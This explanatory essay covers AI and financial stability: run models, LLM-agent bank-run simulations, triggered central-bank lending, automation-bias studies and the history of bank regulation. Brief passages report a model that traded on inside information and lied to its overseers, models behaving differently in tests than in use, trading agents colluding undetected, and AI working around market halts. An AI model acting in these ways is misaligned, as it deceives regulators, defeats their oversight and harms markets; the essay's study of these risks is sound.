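If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all the investors are people, 0.3 when half are AI systems and 0.4 when all are. If θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, replacing all the people with AI systems raises the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%.

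The speed result does not depend on AI being intelligent, because anything that helps investors leave faster has the same effect. Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023. The equations also leave out bargain hunters, who stopped the fall in 2010. In the equations, the first investor to run receives no more than the last, although the reward for leaving early is central to the economists' wider argument.

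They therefore expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. If they are right, central banks could mistake calm for safety, because ordinary measures of volatility would fall while the risk of a severe crisis grew.

### Language models in simulated runs

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents, programs that act on a language model's decisions, would start runs. Their experiments, called FRAIL, used seven models available in September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6.

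In the bank-run experiment, fifteen depositors decided in each of up to twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank had 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 of long-term assets to cover deposits of 15. Each unit of the long-term assets paid 1.131 at the end, but only 0.85 if the bank sold it early. A depositor received 1 for withdrawing, or 1.114 for staying to the end if the bank survived.

With these numbers and equal deposits, the bank can lose eight deposits and still repay the rest in full. If a ninth depositor leaves, the bank is insolvent and the remaining six get about 0.82 each. A depositor who stays therefore gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses about 0.18 if it fails this way, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above roughly 61%. A nervous depositor can reasonably withdraw, although all fifteen would be better off if everyone stayed.

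In the debt-rollover experiment, a borrower owed money to eight creditors, with two loans coming due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. When a loan came due, the creditor could renew it or demand repayment. The borrower had little cash, and none of its assets matured until round 4.

The researchers compared a version with no arrangement to three versions in which depositors and creditors could commit to staying. In one, the bank or borrower could pay them to commit. In another, it could ask them to sign an unpaid agreement, and in the third, they could form their own coalition. The simulation enforced these commitments, but members of an agreement or coalition could leave after giving notice. The researchers ran each version five times with each of the seven models.

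| Arrangement | Bank survived | Borrower met all claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 35 | 6 of 35 |
| Paid commitments | 19 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Unpaid agreement | 25 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Participants' coalition | 26 of 35 | 20 of 35 |

Payment helped less than the free arrangements. Promising bonuses added to a bank's debts and brought it closer to insolvency, so banks made few offers. Early commitment mattered more. When more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, 82% of runs of the experiment ended well, compared with 37% when at most 10% was committed.

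Part of this improvement is mechanical, since committed deposits cannot be withdrawn. But the stated probability of withdrawing also stayed near 20% among depositors outside the coalition, whereas it rose towards 53% without any arrangement. The researchers note that the arrangements also gave agents more up-to-date information, so the promises themselves may explain only part of the improvement.

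The averages combine very different results from different models. With a coalition, the bank survived all 25 attempts with five of the models but only one of ten with the two GPT models. DeepSeek's model never brought down the bank, even without an arrangement, but without one it caused the borrower to default every time. A regulator could not have predicted its behaviour in one setting from its behaviour in the other.

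Fu and colleagues chose settings in which both success and failure were possible, so the failure rates do not predict how often real banks would fail. Even in easier conditions, the bank survived only 3 of 20 times without an arrangement. However, the instructions to depositors included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", which may have encouraged them to withdraw. The same model played every role in each run, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would be steadier.

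The simulation had no central bank, deposit insurance or outside buyer. The results suggest that a visible early commitment can prevent a run, but they do not show whether a central bank's commitment to lend would work the same way.

### Lending that starts automatically

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes triggered facilities, through which a central bank would automatically lend cash or securities once market indicators reached set levels. Banks and perhaps other firms with a large role in important markets would have access. The central bank would decide beforehand which collateral to accept and what haircut to apply, meaning the percentage by which a loan must be smaller than the collateral's value.

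The economists' main argument is that private AI systems would consider the central bank's likely response when deciding whether to run. If they judged it unprepared, they might run when they would otherwise have stayed. A known trigger would also make it pointless to bet on prices falling much below the level at which lending starts.

The economists did not include the facility in their equations, but adding it is simple. If support reduces an investor's loss in a crisis by s, the ratio c/b becomes (c − s)/(b − s). With half the investors using AI, as in the earlier example, halving the loss of 0.4 lowers the threshold from 0.30 to about 0.19, so fewer markets collapse.

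The same support creates moral hazard, because investors take more risk when the central bank has promised it in advance. Haircuts protect the central bank, but large haircuts make the facility less useful. The table uses the investor from the first section, who had $95 million of assets and $90 million of loans after prices fell 5%, and assumes that sales do not move the price further.

| Lender and haircut | Assets the investor can keep | Forced sale | Further price fall before the loan exceeds the collateral |
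|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous private lenders, 20% | $25 million | $70 million | 20% |
| Central bank, 10% | $50 million | $45 million | 10% |
| Central bank, 7% | $71 million | $24 million | 7% |
| Central bank, 5% | $95 million | none | 5.3% |

Only the smallest haircut prevents all forced sales, but it exposes the central bank to losses if prices fall another 6%. It also makes it safer for investors to borrow up to that limit in calm years, since they know they can refinance. Charging a high interest rate on the loans would discourage such borrowing somewhat.

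Traders could also game the trigger. A firm short of cash would benefit if prices fell just far enough to open the facility, and in a thin market a modest sale might push them that low. The central bank could require the price to stay below the trigger for some time, much as South Korea's sidecar requires a rise to last, or it could combine several indicators. But each precaution would slow the response, and the facility is meant to act quickly. Bad data could also open the facility when it isn't needed or keep it closed when it is. MakerDAO's price feed got stuck in March 2020, and on 24 August 2015 the S&P 500 index included outdated prices. Officials could close a facility that had opened by mistake, but recalling its loans during a panic would be hard.

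The economists also suggest a more ambitious version, in which a central bank's own AI would watch for weaknesses, simulate possible responses and carry out the best one, with or without human supervision. This is closer to the optimal control that Kydland and Prescott argued against, whereas a fixed trigger is a published rule of the kind they recommended.

### Asking private AI systems what they would do

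To choose a response, an authority needs to know how the market will react. Danielsson and Uthemann propose AI-to-AI links, direct connections through which an authority's system could question those of private firms:

1. The authority's system describes a scenario, such as a 5% fall in government bonds.
2. Each firm's system answers how much it would sell or withdraw.
3. The authority adds up the answers, estimates the effect on prices and sends the new scenario back.
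4. It repeats this until the answers settle, then starts again with a possible intervention included.

The Bank of England has already run a slower exercise of this kind with people, the System-wide Exploratory Scenario, in two rounds. Stopping after two rounds can miss much of a fall in prices. If each 1% fall causes sales that lower prices by another 0.8%, a 5% shock leads to a total fall of 25%, but the authority would have seen only 12.2% after two rounds of answers.

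The method's weakness is that firms have a reason to appear calm. A bank could expect scrutiny from its supervisor if its system's answers showed that it would sell at once. The AI might also give misleading answers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profit, traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers. Supervisors could compare the answers with each firm's later trades, but trading in ordinary times is a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis.

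By the economists' own theory, the links could even contribute to a run, because each round gives every system information on how the others would react. This is the kind of precise shared signal that makes a self-fulfilling run possible. An authority would be safer using the links in quiet times than during a crisis, when it would most want the answers.

A less risky proposal is a register of the AI systems that firms use for critical tasks. It could show that many banks manage their cash with the same supplier's model, though it would not predict a run.

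### Too few crises to learn from

Danielsson and Uthemann are also sceptical about how well AI can handle a crisis, which is in tension with their proposal to let a central bank's AI choose interventions. At the rate of one crisis every 43 years mentioned earlier, forty years of data from forty countries would give a machine-learning system only about 37 examples, and many of those would come from the same international crisis.

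Crises also differ, partly because authorities close the gaps that caused the last one, so the next tends to begin where they are not looking. Before 2008, much of the information that would have revealed the danger did not exist, and the law prevented authorities from combining some of the information that did. The outcome of a crisis also depends on how particular politicians, central bankers and bank executives react. They often don't know in advance what they will do, and some keep their intentions vague on purpose.

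The economists conclude that AI would be least reliable for the most important decisions, yet people would already trust it because of its good record on routine tasks. They acknowledge some contrary evidence, citing three studies in which machine learning helped to predict financial or fiscal crises. But predicting a crisis is easier than choosing a remedy, because the data on each past crisis show only the remedy that officials tried.

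A simple trigger depends less on such learning, since it only has to detect that a market is in trouble. It also removes one unknown by fixing the central bank's reaction in advance. But somebody still has to choose which markets to watch, and a facility linked to government bonds would not open for a run that began elsewhere.

### Human oversight and market-wide stops

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI agents in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also said that requiring a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Danielsson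 and Uthemann agree that people cannot supervise trading at machine speed, and add that firms that remove people from the process will gain an advantage over those that don't.

Breeden also raised the idea of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a research question, along with whether designers could build public policy aims into agents' objectives.

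Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that such rules would be enough. They credit circuit breakers with containing the volatility caused by high-frequency traders, though the mixed record of trading halts doesn't fully support this. They argue that more capable AI could anticipate a halt and work around it by trading in several markets. For example, it might sell before the halt or move its selling to a market that was still open. They offer no experiment to support this, but futures traded while American shares were halted in March 2020, which shows how a halt in one market can leave another open.

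A kill switch that stopped only AI trading would have further problems. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from AI, and many firms combine AI with human decisions and older programs. The switch would also stop AI systems that were buying. In the 2010 flash crash, prices of individual stocks collapsed partly because firms' programs had paused themselves. Shutting down a single, clearly malfunctioning model is easier to justify, since the rest of the market can keep trading.

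### What the Bank of England had done by late 2026

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he considered how firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. He warned that "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or worsen price swings, and that firms' heads of trading would be responsible if things went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

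By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These dangers can overlap. For example, if several dealers' agents learned to keep a wide gap between buying and selling prices, investors would pay more to trade even in calm markets, and if the same agents all withdrew after a shock, sellers would find no buyers.

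The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and when they interact. But the committee considered agents' use limited in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had some with conditional autonomy and 2% had some with broad autonomy. These figures do not measure how much money the agents controlled.

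Earlier in the year, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's main experiment is Project Logos, which it runs with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. It should help to identify dangerous designs, but it faces the same difficulty as FRAIL. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, and the simulated managers don't face the client, legal and career pressures that real managers do.

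The international rules under discussion also concern individual firms more than the market as a whole. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, called for tighter safeguards on AI agents, according to Seers (2026). Its twelve practices for responsible adoption cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. The Bank's committee has asked for safeguards to increase with agents' authority, but Breeden's June speech still treated market-wide stops as a research question and did not propose automatic lending. She suggested that central banks might build a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how its participants interact. This would serve some of the purposes of AI-to-AI links without requiring firms to connect their systems to the authorities'.

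## Why people follow a model in a crisis and when they overrule it

People follow a model for four reasons, which are easy to confuse because the model's output takes effect in every case. They may believe the model is right, the law may require them to use it, they may earn money or avoid blame by using it, or they may have no time to do anything else.

### Telling the four reasons apart

| Why people follow the model | Evidence that would point to this reason | Remedy |
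|---|---|---|
| They believe it | Their private estimates move to match its output | Show them its past errors and the conditions it was built for |
| The law requires it | They follow it while privately disagreeing, and stop when the duty ends | Change the rule, or settle in advance who may suspend it |
| It brings gain or safety from blame | They follow it less when their pay and reputation no longer depend on it | Change how the organisation pays and judges them |
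| They lack time | They overrule it more often when they have a pause | Slow the process, or make the decision beforehand |

Managers' explanations after a loss are weak evidence of why they followed a model, because "everyone trusted the model" may be sincere or an excuse. A better test is to have people privately write down an estimate before they see the model's output and another afterwards. If the second estimate differs from the model's and they follow the model anyway, they have some reason other than believing its estimate.

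People often follow a model for more than one reason. Managers at UBS trusted AAA ratings and also ran a business that profited from them, whereas Sweden's pensions agency had to apply the brake whatever its staff thought of it. Macroresilience quotes the economist Brian Loasby's argument that people grow careless about a routine's limits when it succeeds. Staff can therefore come to believe in a method that their firm adopted because it was cheap.

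A remedy that addresses one reason for following a model may do nothing about another. Teaching staff about a model's weaknesses won't help if the law requires them to follow it, and giving them more time to decide won't help if their bonuses depend on following it.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias, or trusting automated output over other evidence, can lead to errors of omission or commission. A risk manager who overlooks a position because the risk report leaves it out makes an error of omission. A trader who sells because of an obviously faulty price feed makes an error of commission.

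Packin (2020), in *Consumer Finance and AI*, asked 800 Americans online to imagine investing 15% or 60% of their savings on the advice of a reputable adviser, which was a stockbroker for some and an automated adviser for others. People with the automated adviser were more confident than those with the stockbroker that they had received the best possible recommendation. After learning that the investment had lost 30%, they were also more willing to use the same adviser again. A difference that large would arise by chance in about one in 700 such surveys.

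Packin concludes that faith in algorithms is leading people to stop seeking second opinions, but the survey had no question about whether respondents would seek one. The money was imaginary, and the result may reflect distrust of stockbrokers as much as trust in algorithms. Packin also acknowledges that people who take paid online surveys may trust technology more than most people do.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports almost the opposite result from five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three studies, participants predicted how well real business students had done, and in the other two they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. During a practice round, some participants saw the model's results, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. All participants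 then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

The model was the better choice in every study. In the first, it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, against $1.38 from their own forecasts. But people who had seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model's results and a person's, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly did not lose confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors.

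Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

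These findings are compatible because the participants knew different things. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model, or were indifferent, before they saw its results. People are also less willing to give up their own judgement than a stranger's. Packin's respondents stayed loyal to the adviser after a loss, but they read about a single fall in value, which the market could have caused, and could not compare the adviser's forecasts with their own. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, which is further evidence against a general preference for either.

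Crises are rare, so a risk model can go for years without a visible failure. Its users are then like participants in an experiment who have not yet seen an algorithm's results. They may trust the model too much until its first bad error and then abandon it too completely, even if their own judgement is worse. This conclusion is extrapolated from low-stakes experiments, which mainly test whether people believe the advice, because participants could ignore it without breaking a law or risking their jobs.

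### Experts, deadlines and AI advice

Experts defer less to advice, but their decisions are not always better. Logg and colleagues gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same advice on a weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals largely ignored the advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But three events are too few to judge forecasting skill, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

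In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how experts defer to an AI under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, so their errors were larger when the AI was wrong. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

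Rosbach and colleagues' study is small, and practice may explain part of the improvement because everyone worked alone first. Earlier research on deadlines is mixed, and some experiments found that people rely less on automation when rushed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its answers. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered sound recommendations scored 84.9%, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

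Automation bias, the trial's explanation for the gap, accounts for at most part of it. The second group also went without correct advice in three cases, which could have lowered its scores even if it had spotted every error. A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects.

More time to think may not help people judge when to overrule a model. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Participants tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

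Professionals making real decisions sometimes overrule algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a randomised trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time. In another study, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. But in sentencing, the defendant's race and age helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, so frequent overrides don't necessarily show good judgement.

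### Savings and loans: regulators who waited

Much evidence favours formulas over experts for routine predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than experts. Such studies cover tasks with many similar cases, so they are weaker evidence about crises. The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is evidence against relying on officials' judgement in an emergency.

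Savings and loan associations took deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. The figures in the table come from *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits. Here, a lender is insolvent if its debts exceed its tangible assets.

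| End of year | Insolvent lenders | Their assets ($ billion) | Deposit insurance reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1985 | 705 | 358.3 | 4.6 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

The regulator let most of these lenders stay open, a policy called forbearance. It lowered the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and relaxed the accounting rules. Suppose a failed lender owed depositors $100,000 and held a mortgage that was worth only $80,000 because its interest rate was too low. A healthy lender that took over the failed one could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and write it off over up to 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's reported capital.

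Officials expected the lenders to recover when interest rates fell. Rates fell and the industry made a profit in 1983, but the number of insolvent lenders kept rising. Leaving an insolvent lender open is dangerous because its owners have little left to lose. Suppose a lender is $10 million short and makes a bet with equal chances of gaining $15 million or losing $25 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but gives the owners an even chance of being left with $5 million instead of nothing. The deposit insurer's expected loss rises from $10 million to $17.5 million.

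A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent lenders in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The eventual cost was about $160 billion. Delay was clearly expensive, though it does not explain the whole difference, since many lenders became insolvent later.

Poor judgement was only part of the problem. Federal Reserve History's *Savings and Loan Crisis* emphasises that the insurance fund had far too little money to close all the failed lenders. The regulator also had too few trained examiners, and paid them about a third less than the Federal Reserve paid its own. The lenders owned the regional banks that supervised them. A strict closure rule would not have supplied the missing money, but it would have made it harder for Congress to delay providing it.

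### The capital triggers of 1991

Banks had received similar leniency. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), by the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases it reviewed. It proposed "tripwires" that would force them to respond to specific unsafe practices. Congress adopted a version called prompt corrective action the same year. The law divides banks into five categories, mainly by capital. A bank in one of the top two, well capitalised and adequately capitalised, faces few restrictions. Below them, the consequences become more severe:

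1. An undercapitalised bank, typically one with total capital below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth.
2. If this ratio falls below 6%, the bank is significantly undercapitalised. Regulators can then take steps such as making it sell shares or replace its managers.
3. A bank is critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. This starts what American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* calls a "countdown" to finding a solution or closing. Regulators normally have 90 days.

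The first severe test of prompt corrective action came after 2007, when more than 300 banks failed at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) found that every bank that went through the process and failed cost the fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to assets, as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. According to *Fixing prompt corrective action*, studies of the crisis found that the average loss rate was higher than before the 1991 law.

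The main weakness is that reported capital falls late. A bank with $100 million of assets and $10 million of reported capital could look healthy even if it will lose $11 million on loans it has not yet written down. When it writes them down, it becomes insolvent before the intermediate steps can work. GAO found that measures of loan quality and liquidity gave useful earlier warnings.

Regulators also had discretion to act before a trigger but used it inconsistently. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases regulators did nothing, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or reached a trigger. The results are therefore poor evidence for replacing the rule with more discretion.

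The comparison of losses doesn't show that the triggers were useless either. It covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out banks that raised capital to avoid a trigger or recovered after reaching one. The crisis was also far more severe than the years before it.

In 2023 the triggers did not operate before Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed, because all three still counted as well capitalised. Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses, almost as much as its equity, on bonds that accounting rules let it carry at cost. Counting those losses would have given an earlier warning, but once depositors began to run, a 90-day timetable was far too slow.

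Most of the 29 experts and industry representatives whom GAO surveyed in 2011 wanted to change the triggers, for example by adding one for loan quality. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing the capital ratios with a ratio that accounts for loans borrowers have stopped repaying. Regulators could then have acted earlier at many of the banks that failed after 2007. The change would have made little difference at Silicon Valley Bank, whose main problems were bond losses and nervous depositors.

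### What makes an override possible

Somebody must have the authority to act and must hear about the problem. Savings and loan examiners could see losses, but until 1987 they could not make a lender set money aside to cover them. Supervisors with more power sometimes received the examiners' reports months late. In October 1987, by contrast, LOR's trader could ask one of the firm's partners within the trading day whether to keep selling. At the London Metal Exchange, managers had the power to cancel the nickel trades but were asleep when the price rose sharply.

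Systems often have to be designed to give people time, as with the five-second pause that interrupted the flash crash. A pause is most useful before a step that is hard to reverse, such as selling a borrower's collateral. It helps much less if people have nothing new to consider.

A second check on a model helps only to the extent that it relies on different information. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of a model's errors. If the checks are independent, together they miss only 1% of errors. If they rely on the same assumptions, as UBS's risk model and stress tests did, they may miss the same errors, and then the second check adds nothing.

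*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to provide such a check. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both kinds of information together, it is unclear which one helped. They may also have deferred to the ratings instead of judging more carefully, which would be a problem whenever all the models made the same mistake.

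An official who overrules a model also needs protection. Suppose an official would suffer 10 units of career damage for wrongly overruling an approved model, but only 2 for following it when it is wrong. If q is the chance that the model is wrong, overruling it is safer for the official only when 2q is greater than 10(1 − q), or when q exceeds 83%. If both mistakes do equal harm to the public, the official should overrule the model whenever q exceeds 50%. Canada's dismissal of its chief actuary, whatever the reason, would have made the personal risk seem larger to his successors.

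Following a model isn't always safer for someone's career than overruling it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. Following a model probably protects people most where everyone in an industry uses the same one. Officials can also have too little to fear from waiting, as the savings and loan regulators did. An organisation therefore has to review decisions not to overrule a model as well as decisions to overrule it, and judge both by what people knew at the time.

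Allowing small overrides can make people more willing to use a good model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people accepted an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, banks in the 2009 stress test could depart from the suggested loss rates if they produced evidence. If an organisation records the reasons for each adjustment, it can check later whether the changes improved on the model. Crises are too rare to provide many examples, so it would have to keep these records in ordinary years too.
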